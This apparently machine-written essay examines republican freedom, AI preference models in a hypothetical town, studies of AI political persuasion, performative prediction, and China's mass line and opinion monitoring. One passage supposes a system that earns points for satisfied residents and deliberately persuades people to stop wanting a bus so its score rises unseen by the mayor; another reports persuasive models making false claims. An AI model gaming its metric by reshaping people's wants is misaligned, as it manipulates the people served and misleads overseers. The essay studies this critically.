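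Non-domination depends on whether residents can contest and replace the model. Oddly, residents in the third row count as free even though they live under a ban that most of them oppose. Pettit would say they are living with a mistake they have the power to correct. But if the repeal takes three months, they lose about 13 Sundays, which surely matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection by imagining a community whose rules are all properly controlled but regulate life in the smallest detail. Few people would want to live there, so many republicans accept that non-interference has some value too.

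The "free" in the first row also needs a condition. If 300 residents want quiet Sundays and lose, they should have good reason to think their loss was "tough luck", as Pettit (2026) puts it in *Domination and Subordination*, and not the result of a hostile will. Pettit's example is a decision to build a prison in someone's backyard. Residents who are always in the minority may not have good reason to think their losses are only bad luck.

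The second row describes another kindly master. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies the argument to a hypothetical AI governor far more capable than any human. Even if it were perfectly benevolent, it would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions. Robert Dahl criticized rule by wise guardians on the grounds that nobody has the necessary knowledge and virtue, but the republican objection applies even to a guardian who has both.

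The paper adds that citizens would find it hard to control a system that greatly outperforms them. For example, residents might have a right to challenge the model's forecasts in court but have no expert who could tell the judge whether a forecast was wrong. A town that fits the first row by law could then belong in the second in practice.

### Software without a will

If the mayor's will is the problem, handing his decisions to software might seem to solve it. Sparks and Jayaram's *Rule by Automation* (2022) argues that automation can reduce domination when it is used to apply laws, as with cameras that issue traffic fines. The paper is not about systems that make laws. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has some power over everyone he meets, even if voters approved the rule and a court hears complaints. Software that applied a fixed rule would have no will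 or intentions, so in Pettit's sense it could not dominate anyone. It would also treat like cases alike, so people could plan around it, and no one would need to flatter it.

Someone still has to design the software and decide to use it. Sparks and Jayaram agree that a bank's lending algorithm may simply carry out the bankers' wishes. They think automation reduces domination if the people's representatives introduce the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it considers only factors that everyone can accept. The mayor's model fails at least the first two conditions.

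Hamilton focuses on the companies that build and own such systems. In one of his cases, Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor, and OpenAI ended the campaign by blocking his access. Hamilton grants that the decision may have been reasonable, but it meant that a private company had removed a possible candidate from a ballot. A town that ran on a company's model would depend on that company every day, and an update could change the town's policies without a vote.

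Some of Hamilton's other examples apply the idea of domination too broadly. He describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements won't spoil the surprise. Having to do this is a nuisance, but it hardly threatens a basic liberty. Hamilton regards his argument as compatible with Sparks and Jayaram's, and he is right, because they all want citizens to be able to hold the people behind a system to account.

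The claim that software has no will is less certain. Sparks and Jayaram make an exception for highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they considered a remote prospect in 2022. In his 2026 paper, Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. A speed camera barely fits this description, but an AI system that makes and revises plans to keep a town satisfied fits much better and might therefore dominate people even if it had no owner.

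If software is not an agent and nobody controls it, the republican objection does not apply, because the residents would be under no one's power even though they could not change the system. Defenders of collective self-rule could still object that the residents take no part in governing themselves. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that people would also lose someone to blame or resent, since they can sensibly resent a judge, who may care what they think, but not a program. They are not sure how much this matters.

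### Is only the probability of interference important?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer doubt that non-domination is a separate kind of freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider the term an obscure name for being secure against interference. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the mayor will interfere with a resident's speech this year, and a 5 percent chance that an elected council would. On their view, the resident is freer under the mayor if nothing else differs.

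This view can explain much of what is wrong with living under a master. Pettit notes that Carter and Kramer consider a person's overall freedom, so threats can reduce it. For example, if a master whips slaves for insolence, a slave cannot both speak his mind and avoid being whipped. The mayor or a successor may also turn hostile. If the chance of this is 2 percent each year, the chance that it happens within 30 years is about 45 percent. So even someone who cares only about probabilities may have good reason to want elections.

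Pettit replies that likely interference and another person's power to interfere are separate reasons for concern, and that the power remains a concern however unlikely its use. Interference can be made less likely by making the master a better person, as the old advice books for princes tried to do, or by making him less of a master. Republicans want the second, while a preference model helps with the first because it tells a well-meaning mayor what people want.

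The disagreement is hardest to settle if the mayor is certain to stay kind. Carter and Kramer can then say that the residents are completely free, while Pettit has to argue that depending on someone's goodwill is bad in itself. Most people's intuitions about slavery seem to support Pettit. But Jake Zuehl, whom Pettit quotes, observes that slavery is wrong in many ways, so it is hard to tell which of them we are reacting to.

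### Kolodny's two objections

Niko Kolodny argues that if the mere ability to interfere is enough for domination, then domination is everywhere. For example, the other 999 voters in the town could unite to drive out the orchard owner. No constitution can remove this possibility, because whoever is strong enough to stop them could also drive out the owner.

Pettit answers that a group might come to have this power, but that no group has it yet. The neighbours dominate the orchard owner only if they can act together, which requires each of them to know that the others would help. In Pettit's example, someone walks into a café full of hostile racists. The group already has power over the newcomer if each customer knows that the rest would back an order to leave, but not otherwise.

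The distinction is sound, but it makes domination depend on what people know about their neighbours, which a preference model could change. If the mayor publishes a prediction that 700 residents would support seizing the orchard, he may give those residents the knowledge they were missing. An accurate model could therefore create domination among residents even if the mayor never misused it.

Kolodny's other objection is that people's real complaint is about inferiority. On this view, having a master is bad because it means standing below another person in a hierarchy. He would object to the mayor, who has far more power than anyone else and answers to nobody. But he thinks only natural persons can be someone's superior, so residents could not be inferior to the model itself. If nobody had any influence over the model, they would also all have equal influence over it, as in a lottery.

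Pettit replies that this view is too lenient toward kind masters. As he reports it, unequal power makes someone inferior only if the stronger person uses or endorses the power, or the weaker one submits to it. In Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Nora's husband Torvald has legal power over her. On this view, if Torvald regretted this power and never used it, and Nora did not defer to him, she would no longer be inferior, although the law would be the same. Pettit thinks she would still need a change in the law.

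The mayor does use his power, so Kolodny can require more of him. Among other things, officials should act only for impersonal reasons, obey their own rules, answer to citizens and give them equal influence. Pettit points out that it is unclear whether a constitution must force officials to meet these conditions or whether they may choose to. If choosing is enough, a conscientious mayor might stop being anyone's superior while keeping the power to change his mind. Inferiority explains well why people resent a ruler who looks down on them, but domination better explains the residents' dependence on a respectful one.

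### Pettit against Rousseau's assembly

Like earlier republicans, Rousseau also wanted to protect people from personal dependence. But only a powerful state can stop a landowner from dominating his labourers, and such a state can dominate everyone. Pettit rejects Rousseau's solution, a single assembly in which the general will governs. According to *Pettit and Rousseau* (2019), he thinks Rousseau faces a dilemma, because it is hard to defend freedom as non-domination while rejecting representation. Citizens outvoted in Rousseau's assembly have no higher authority to appeal to.

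Pettit prefers what he calls the Italian-Atlantic republican tradition, which divided power between bodies that could check one another. In his 2026 paper, he names three powers that a state should not have. The first is the power to trap people, so a constitution should let them leave. The second is the power to single people out, so laws should be general and stable, and independent courts should apply them. The third is the power to make whatever general laws it likes, so citizens need elections and the means to contest decisions in court, in the press and in the streets. Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014) explains that he considers elections insufficient because a majority can use them to oppress a minority, and that he therefore thinks people must be able to challenge even popular decisions.

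Kolodny objects to Pettit that a people strong enough to control the state seems strong enough to dominate any one citizen. Rousseau and Hobbes both saw the same difficulty with checks on a sovereign. Pettit replies that the people who check a state are more like lifeguards with a plan for each kind of emergency than like a council that can plan anything it wants. The constitution gives each of them a part in voting out a government or protesting against it, but it gives them no joint plan for persecuting the orchard owner. Rousseau's assembly is much more like the council, because it can pass any general law.

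This answer works as long as people keep to the constitution. Pettit admits that people can sometimes act outside it, as Americans did when they adopted a new one in 1787, and that they might do so to persecute someone. Dividing power makes that less likely but cannot rule it out.

*Pettit and Rousseau* argues that Rousseau's theory can justify contestation if we understand the general will roughly as John Rawls did. This reading may improve the theory, but it gives citizens a protection that *The Social Contract* does not.

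Under a constitution like Pettit's, the town could keep the mayor's software. An elected council might consult it every week and usually make the same decisions he did, but the anglers would no longer have to rely on the mayor to notice its mistakes. If an update led the software to recommend closing the river, they could demand to see the survey data, take the council to court and campaign to replace both the council and the model.

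## Does a ruler who manipulates people's beliefs gain a stronger claim to know their true will?

The comparison of the four towns took residents' wants as given and covered only whether a model predicted them and who controlled the model. But rulers also influence what people want. Suppose the reservoir town's previous mayor owned the only radio station and spent twenty years telling listeners that a reservoir would poison their wells. He retires, and the residents vote 600 to 400 against building one. His successor then finds files showing that he made up the danger. If she accepts the result, the old mayor is in a sense still governing the town. She could argue that the vote is poor evidence of what residents want, and that someone has to work out what they would have wanted without the broadcasts.

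This argument is partly right, because people who have heard only one side, and a false one, have had little chance to form a view of their own. That is a reason to doubt the vote, as it was when the newspaper lied about the drought, but it doesn't give anyone the right to override the result. The argument is much weaker if the mayor making it also made the broadcasts.

### When the deceiver is also the judge

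Rousseau wrote that the people "is never corrupted, but it is often deceived", and that it seems to will what is bad only when it is deceived. A ruler could cite this deception as a reason to dismiss a vote, but Rousseau's claim that the people is never corrupted weakens that argument. If deception leaves the people's will intact, the remedy is to stop deceiving them and let them judge again. They would need a guardian only if their will itself had been corrupted.

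Now suppose the present mayor owns the station and has campaigned for the reservoir for ten years. If the residents vote for it, they may only be repeating what he told them, so he has good reason to call that result corrupted. He has no good reason to say the same of a vote against it, which would be better evidence than usual because the residents held to their refusal under constant pressure to say yes.

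Courts face a similar problem when a party to a lawsuit destroys documents. English and American courts may infer that the documents would have hurt that party's case, and they do not treat the party's own account of the contents as conclusive.

Berlin considered a ruler who goes further and changes what people want. He imagined a tyrant or "hidden persuader" who conditions his subjects, or his customers, until they lose their original wishes and embrace the life he has invented for them. The term probably echoes *The Hidden Persuaders*, Vance Packard's 1957 book about advertising. Berlin thought this tyrant had created "the very antithesis of political freedom", even though his subjects may well feel free and would count as liberated if freedom meant being able to do what one wishes. Berlin also wrote, following Kant, that lying to people treats them as less than human, even when the lie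 is for their own benefit.

The example also bears on consent, because the tyrant's subjects want what he gives them. He doesn't need to claim that they want it unknowingly, since a poll or an accurate preference model would show that they want it. Any objection has to be about how they came to want it.

### Wants that power has shaped

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the term adaptive preferences for cases like this, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have without choosing to or noticing. Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which someone deliberately trains himself to want different things. A labourer who has never had a vote may say that politics doesn't interest him, and a ruler who counts only satisfied wishes will find nothing wrong. Elster's test is whether the person was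 free to choose otherwise. If the labourer gets the vote and still doesn't use it, his indifference is more likely to be his own.

In *Power* (1974), Steven Lukes argued that the powerful may shape people's wants so that no grievance arises, as well as winning open disputes and keeping others off the agenda. One of his main examples was Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring Indiana cities. East Chicago adopted controls in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, did so only in 1962. The company hardly had to campaign against controls, because people anticipated how it might react. Lukes thought it safe to assume that the people of Gary would rather not be poisoned.

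That assumption is reasonable because almost everyone wants clean air. It is much harder to say what the town would have wanted for the valley, since well-informed people disagree about that. Lukes also saw that a ruler could exploit talk of people's "real interests". He answered that the people under power must identify those interests themselves, by choosing independently of the powerful, for example through democratic participation. In the town, this makes the mayor the person least entitled to say what residents would want without his influence.

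Elster doubted that rulers can usually produce such wants on purpose. People who cannot change their situation have their own reasons to accept it, so their resignation may benefit rulers who did not cause it. If he is right, a population's contentment proves neither manipulation nor consent.

Bernard Williams stated the rule for consent most directly. His "critical theory principle", in the posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), is that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. It is difficult to say when power has "produced" acceptance, because every state runs schools, and Williams did not think that this alone disqualified what its citizens believe. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he asked whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it.

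Williams's principle matters because manipulation can succeed in making people believe a ruler is legitimate. Engel (2026) argues in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a government's legitimacy in practice depends largely on what citizens believe about it, and that governments may use AI for "perception management". If the mayor's broadcasts convince people that he has a right to rule, he has legitimacy in Weber's descriptive sense, but under Williams's principle their belief does not support his claim to legitimacy in the normative sense.

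Lukes and Williams give people under a ruler a reason to discount apparent consent, but they don't give the ruler a reason to discount dissent. If 600 people accept the reservoir because the mayor conditioned them, he can no longer cite their acceptance. This does not show that the other 400 accept it, or that anyone who refuses would accept it if freed from some other influence.

Authority does sometimes pass to someone else for a time after long propaganda. The Allies who occupied Germany in 1945 banned the Nazi party, licensed newspapers and governed without asking the Germans. But they based their authority on victory, not on what Germans truly willed, and they soon held elections, with local voting in the American zone beginning in January 1946. In eleven American surveys between November 1945 and December 1946, an average of 47 percent of respondents called National Socialism a good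 idea badly carried out. The Americans had strong reasons to distrust German opinion, but they still let Germans vote. By the same reasoning, the mayor's successor might postpone a vote for a few months while she publishes the station's files, but she would have no power over what the town decides.

### How far AI can move opinions

Recent studies of how much a conversation with an AI model changes people's political views offer some evidence on whether rulers can produce wants on purpose. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans chatted with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Talking to the pro-Harris model for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, and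 similar chats in Canada and Poland moved people about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

People also changed how they said they would vote. In Canada, people who talked to a model supporting the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre were 9.8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked to one supporting his rival, Mark Carney. When Lin and colleagues told the models to avoid facts and evidence, that difference fell by 6.9 points.

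Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes such models persuasive by having 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to supply information moved it by 10.6. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. So a mayor with a digital twin of every resident might not persuade residents much better than a mayor who sent everyone the same arguments.

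Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78 percent of the time under other instructions, but 62 percent of the time when told to use information. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since telling one model to fabricate evidence did not make it more persuasive. A ruler who asks a model only to be persuasive might therefore spread falsehoods without intending to.

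In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human experts over 18,978 conversations. AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. A model held to human length and speed only tied with debaters the researchers had coached. People were also poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether they felt their partner had lied.

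Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. An initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

A ruler may care more about what people do than what they believe. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions under their own names. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was mostly among people who already agreed. If all 1,000 of the town's voters had such a conversation and the effects were the same size, the mayor would gain roughly 130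 to 200 signatures for the reservoir. Most might come from people who already wanted it, but he could still present the petition as evidence that voters had changed their minds.

### From a paid survey to a state

These experiments may overstate what a government could do. The participants were paid for their attention, and in Lin and colleagues' experiments they knew that the model would try to persuade them. The median conversation in the comparison with debaters lasted fourteen minutes, and outside a survey few people may want to discuss water policy with a chatbot for that long. They also hear opposing arguments. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased, and residents would have good reason to think that of the mayor's own chatbot.

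The experiments may also understate how far a state can shift opinion. A state can repeat its message for years, begin in primary school, punish people who contradict it and remove opposing arguments. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models. None of the persuasion experiments tested what happens when people never hear a reply. They show that a private conversation can be used to deliberately shift opinion by about ten points for a while, which is more than Elster's doubts might suggest, but not how much twenty years of broadcasting would shift it.

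Unlike a propagandist, the researchers have a control group of similar people who did not have the conversation, so they know what participants would have said without it. Once a ruler's messages have reached everyone, no such group is left, and nobody can measure what the town would have thought without him.

### A forecast that makes itself true

Persuasion can also make a preference model look accurate. Suppose 40 percent of residents support the reservoir, but the mayor's model estimates that 60 percent do. He believes the model and starts a campaign to help people "recognise" what they want. Each round of messages closes half the gap between actual support and the estimate.

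*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction (2022)* gives a formula for this kind of drift:

new value = α × forecast + (1 − α) × old value

α is the strength of the pull towards the forecast, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (a complete pull). The formula describes one step, and the table shows the results of three steps with α at one half. It also shows what would have happened if the model's forecast had been 20 percent and the mayor had campaigned against the reservoir.

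| Round | Support if the model says 60% | Support if the model says 20% | Error in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 20 points |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 10 points |
| 2 | 55% | 25% | 5 points |
| 3 | 57.5% | 22.5% | 2.5 points |

After three rounds, the mayor can report that his model is within 2.5 points of the truth. A model that predicted the opposite would have been just as accurate in the same town, so this accuracy is no evidence that his model ever detected what residents wanted. The rounds showed only that residents respond to messages.

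Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes how such a prediction can succeed by learning, which means fitting the world as it is, or by steering, which means moving the world to where the prediction fits better. A model's final error is its error under existing conditions plus the change in error that its use causes. For the mayor, that is 20 + (−17.5) = 2.5 points, so the whole improvement came from steering. The paper compares some stable outcomes of this process to echo chambers, because the data that a model helped to create give no reason to change it.

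The mayor cannot excuse himself by saying that every public forecast has some influence. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can affect the outcome and still come true, as long as the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. With support at 40 percent and α at one half, the mayor could have published a forecast of 40 percent, which would have come true at once without shifting support.

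Steering people's views also makes those views harder to learn. *Performative Learning Theory (2026)* finds a trade-off between changing a population and reliably learning its properties, and illustrates it with a job centre whose predictions decide who gets training. The more effectively the mayor campaigns, the less he can learn from his data about residents' views before he started.

Someone could expose the ruler by withholding the campaign's messages from a hundred randomly chosen residents. If about 40 of them support the reservoir while 57.5 percent of the other residents do, the model was wrong and the campaign produced the extra support. Stopping the campaign would be another test. If its effect faded as much as that of the AI conversations, the gain of 17.5 points would shrink to about 2.5 within a year, and support would fall to about 42 or 43 percent.

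### Serving wants by changing them

A system can steer people even if nobody intends it to. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe how recommender systems learn from what people click on while also influencing what they click on next. Both behaviour and preferences may change over time as a result. They argue that trying to build AI that satisfies human preferences is futile unless designers recognise that AI can change those preferences.

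Suppose, for example, that 700 of the well-run town's 1,000 residents want a late bus, the other 300 don't, and a system earns a point for each resident who gets what he or she wants. Running the bus earns 700 points. Persuading 500 of the 700 that they would rather be home early, then running no bus, earns 800 and costs less. The system has then deliberately produced Elster's sour grapes, and a satisfaction survey would show an improvement. The mayor may never learn about the persuasion if he looks only at the score.

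### Telling persuasion from manipulation

The mayor might reply that all politics shapes people's preferences, as Rousseau's defenders can say of all education, and that his opponents would have used the radio station if they had owned it. But if no one's will is free of influence, he cannot claim to have recovered one that is. Some kinds of influence are also still worse than others.

Franklin and colleagues collect several proposals for separating acceptable influences on people's preferences from unacceptable ones. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The philosopher Ben Colburn objects to hidden influences because they prevent people from correctly understanding why they have the resulting preference. Franklin and colleagues add that people have preferences about how their preferences change, so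 one can ask whether they would accept a particular way of changing them. For example, someone might welcome an argument that changes their mind but resent being frightened into the same change.

The AI conversations are a hard case for these tests. Participants in the American election experiment knew that the model wanted to persuade them, so nothing was hidden in Colburn's sense, and the models mostly gave reasons, which seems to meet Sunstein's test. Yet many of the reasons were false, and people could not tell which. In the experiments with debaters, the unconstrained models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, far more than anyone could check in fourteen minutes. A test based only on openness and the giving of reasons will therefore pass some conversations that leave people badly misled. The test must also consider whether the claims are true and whether people have time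 and opportunity to hear them answered.

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues apply a similar standard to whole societies in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*. They think collective self-determination requires that citizens can form, contest and revise their beliefs without systematic distortion. No real electorate fully meets this standard. But it concerns conditions that a government can improve or damage, so it does not require anyone to know what the people would conclude.

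If the mayor gives his opponents equal time on the radio, publishes corrected drought figures, and then wins a vote, he has influenced the residents a great deal. But he also has their actual consent, so he does not need to claim to know their true will. If he keeps his opponents off the air and wins by the same margin, they can fairly ask for another vote.

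## How does the Chinese party-state use opinion data to claim that it represents the people?

The Chinese Communist Party has never faced a competitive national election, whereas the mayor who kept his opponents off the air still had to win a vote. The Party also controls the news media and censors the internet, yet it describes its decisions as what the people want. It can point to the enormous amount of information about public opinion that officials and their contractors collect every day. The doctrine that links this information to the Party's authority is much older than the internet.

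### From the masses, to the masses

Mao Zedong set out the doctrine of the mass line in *Some Questions Concerning Methods of Leadership* (1943), when his party governed only parts of China. He described correct leadership as a cycle.

1. Officials gather the "scattered and unsystematic ideas" of the masses.
2. They study these ideas and work them into a systematic policy.
3. They explain the policy until the masses embrace it as their own and act on it.
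4. They find out in practice whether the ideas were correct, and begin again.

In the reservoir town, the mayor might hear that taps run dry in August, that pipes leak and that people love the valley. He concludes that the town needs a reservoir, and sends officials to every street to explain this until people agree. His conclusion is the decisive step, because he chooses how to interpret what people said. People's views also do not count equally. Mao divided any group of people into the active, the intermediate and the backward, and told leaders to rely on the first to raise or win over the others.

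| | Mayor with a preference model | Mass line | Rousseau's assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathers opinions? | The mayor | Party officials | Citizens vote for themselves |
| Who decides which are correct? | The mayor | The Party | The majority |
| Can people refuse the result? | They did, and he ignored them | They can object, but have no binding vote | Yes |

Unlike the true-will claim, the mass line makes a prediction that could turn out to be false. Mao wrote that people would come to embrace the policy, not that they already wanted it without knowing it. In a 1944 speech on cultural work, he said that the masses "must make up their own minds" and that officials should wait if people did not yet see the need for a change.

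The doctrine includes no procedure for the people to veto a policy, though they would have a veto if officials always had to wait for their agreement. In 1945 another Party leader, Liu Shaoqi, criticised both officials who forced policies on people too early and those who gave way to the "erroneous ideas of the masses". The Party decided which of these mistakes an official had made. *A Mass Line for the Digital Age* (Cohen, 2016) explains that, under the theory, there is only one correct view and only the Party can identify it. The Party also has the power to command, which Rousseau's Legislator lacks.

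### The mass line goes online

Xi Jinping, who became the Party's leader in 2012, revived the doctrine. In his *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* (2016), he said that public opinion had moved online and that officials must learn to "march the mass line through the network". He told them to read what people write, take up good suggestions and welcome even painful criticism. He also told them to clear up "muddled understandings" and correct mistaken views, but he did not explain how officials would know when they, and not the public, were mistaken.

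The fullest official account is *China: Democracy That Works*, a white paper from China's State Council Information Office (2021). It appeared days before the United States held a Summit for Democracy, and Wang Zhongyuan notes that China was not invited. The white paper calls China's system "whole-process people's democracy" because people are supposed to take part in consultation, decision-making, management and oversight as well as elections. Its main criticism of other systems is that voters wake up for an election and then go dormant. Rousseau similarly considered the English free only while they were electing Parliament.

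More than 900 million Chinese citizens took part in local elections in 2016 and 2017. But citizens directly elect only the township and county congresses, and from there each congress elects the one above it. There are no opposition parties. China's State Council Information Office says that the Party consults eight smaller parties and other groups, which accept its leadership, and that it "adopts those which are sound" among their suggestions. The Office also defends "dictatorship" over a "tiny minority" in the interests of the great majority. The government decides who belongs to that minority, just as Robespierre's government decided who was an enemy of the people.

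A white paper reproduced in The World and Japan Database (2021) gives an example of the mass line at work. When the Party drafted its proposals for the 2021–2025 economic plan, it received about a million online messages. Staff reduced these to just over 1,000 suggestions, and the drafters made 366 changes reflecting 546 opinions. That is about one change for every 2,700 messages, which may be reasonable, since many people probably asked for the same things. According to the white paper, the drafters accepted every "pertinent" suggestion, though they also decided which suggestions were pertinent.

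### Opinion as something to monitor

Officials get most of their information about public opinion without anyone sending it to them. They call this information *yuqing*, a term for public sentiment as something to monitor and manage. In ChinaFile's *Message Control*, the literary scholar Perry Link explains that the word refers roughly to what the people under the officials' rule are expressing, especially about that rule.

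ChinaFile analysed about 3,100 procurement notices from 2007 to 2020 in which government bodies sought monitoring software and services. The buyers included propaganda departments and police, but also courts, hospitals and tax offices. Traffic police in Lanzhou wanted round-the-clock monitoring of what people wrote about them. One county wanted a system that would rank its departments by popularity. The city of Jiayuguan hoped to deal with "hidden dangers" of instability before they grew.

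A company affiliated with the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, sells public opinion monitoring to government offices. Since 2013 the newspaper's online monitoring centre has also helped a government agency train "Internet Public Opinion Analysts".

In February 2020, Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan whom police had punished for warning about the new coronavirus, died of it, and the internet filled with grief and anger. A company called Warming High-Tech drafted a report for the central authorities, saying that the anger demanded an urgent response. The company recommended giving more help to the affected regions, publicly recognizing Li's contribution, and finding "rumors" and shutting them down. Officials who read the report would have had a fairly accurate picture of what people felt. According to ChinaFile, such services aim to let officials learn of complaints without other citizens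 seeing them.

People can also contact the government directly. According to the white paper, the national Message Board for Leaders had handled nearly 2.8 million requests, suggestions and complaints since 2006. City hotlines connected 72.3 percent of calls in 2020, after an average wait of about 16 seconds. These figures show that the channels are busy and fairly quick, but they don't show how often people get what they ask for.

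Local officials may also hide problems from Beijing to protect their careers, so a local office that buys monitoring software may use it to find complaints before its superiors do. The central government therefore needs several sources of information, partly to check on its own officials.

### What happens to a complaint

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested what makes officials answer requests. They posted a request on the websites of 2,103 county governments, in the name of a man who said he and his wife had lost their jobs and could not get a minimum-income benefit. They added a sentence to some of the requests, chosen at random.

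| Added sentence | Counties that replied |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Others are in the same situation, and we may act together | 42% |
| I will have to report this to higher officials | 40% |
| I am a long-standing Party member | 36% |

The last figure is not statistically different from the first. The family's hardship was the same in every version, so the threats caused the difference. The threat of joint action also raised the share of counties that replied publicly, from 21 percent to about 31 percent.

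Elected politicians also respond to threats, since voters can remove them. But voters use a legal procedure, while the man in the experiment had to hint at something the state regards as a danger. The experiment also measured only replies, and a polite reply may not lead to any money.

Hu, Gong and Zhao (2025), in *Mechanical Responsiveness*, examined what the government's replies contained in 861 online petitions from one district of a large Chinese city. They also interviewed 64 people, including 28 petition officials and 22 petitioners. The government resolved 31 percent of the cases, took some action on another 38 percent without necessarily solving the problem, and merely replied to the rest. The resolved cases include simple questions, such as how to apply for a newborn's health insurance. If these requests for information are excluded, the government resolved only about 23 percent.

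The officials' own statistics looked much better. Officials recorded 91 percent of environmental complaints as completed, but had fully resolved only 32 percent. "Completion rate is not the same as resolution rate," one official explained. Completion usually meant that officials had told the petitioner the outcome. When residents asked the government to dismantle chemical plants that gave off toxic gas, it thanked them for their support and replied that a rural housing project was on hold.

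Hu and colleagues call this "mechanical responsiveness". Superiors can see how fast an official answers and can punish delay, so officials answer on time whether or not they can help. The petition office often can't, because it has no power over the departments that could fix the problem. The system does solve some problems, and officials cleared rubbish from a riverbank within a week. But a leader in Beijing who looked only at completion rates would think people had got far more of what they wanted than they had.

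### The case for judging by results

The political scientist Wang Shaoguang defends the system on different grounds. In a 2014 essay, he contrasted "representative" democracy, which relies on elections, with "representational" democracy, which he thought people should judge by whether the government responds to their needs. Elections and lobbying favour people who have the time, money and education to make demands. The mass line requires officials to seek out people who would never come to them. A labourer who works fourteen hours a day in the orchard is too tired to attend a meeting, so he might get more from a good official's visit.

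This is a serious argument, and the government has results to support it. The white paper cites basic medical insurance for more than 1.3 billion people and the end of absolute poverty. Public anger has also changed national policy. In 2003 a young migrant, Sun Zhigang, died after being beaten in a detention centre for people without local papers. Newspapers and internet users protested, and the government abolished that form of detention within months.

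Surveys seem to show that Chinese people approve of their government. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports on face-to-face interviews with more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016. Satisfaction with the central government rose from 86 to 93 percent, and satisfaction with township governments, the lowest level, rose from 44 to 70 percent. The low early figure for townships suggests that people were not simply afraid to criticise any level of government. But complaining about a township is much safer than complaining about Beijing, so the high figure for the central government is harder to trust.

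Defenders of collective self-rule would still object that people can get what they need without having decided anything. Someone also has to judge what people need, and under the mass line the Party again makes that judgment.

### What frightened people say

Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hide their views. They show one group three harmless statements and ask each person how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group gets the same three plus "I support the government". If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60 percent support the government, though nobody has had to say whether they do.

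*Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) used this method in an online survey in China. On four measures of support, direct questions gave results about 25 percentage points higher than lists did. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found more than 90 percent support with direct questions, but only 50 to 70 percent with lists.

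The same method gave a different result in Russia. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) estimated from lists that about 80 percent of Russians supported Vladimir Putin in early 2015, within 10 points of the direct answers. When the researchers repeated the work between 2020 and 2022, the gap was 10 to 20 points. But lists with an added item that was not sensitive also gave estimates that were too low, so longer lists may make people undercount. Some of the Chinese gap could have the same cause, which makes 25 points only a rough estimate of how many people hid their views out of fear. Even the lower Chinese figures show that at least half of those surveyed support the Party, though they undermine the near-unanimity that it cites.

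When people are afraid to disagree, surveys mislead even a ruler who sincerely wants to know the truth. If 600 of the reservoir town's 1,000 voters oppose the reservoir, but half of them say they support it out of fear, a survey will show 700 in favour, and a preference model trained on that survey will repeat the error.

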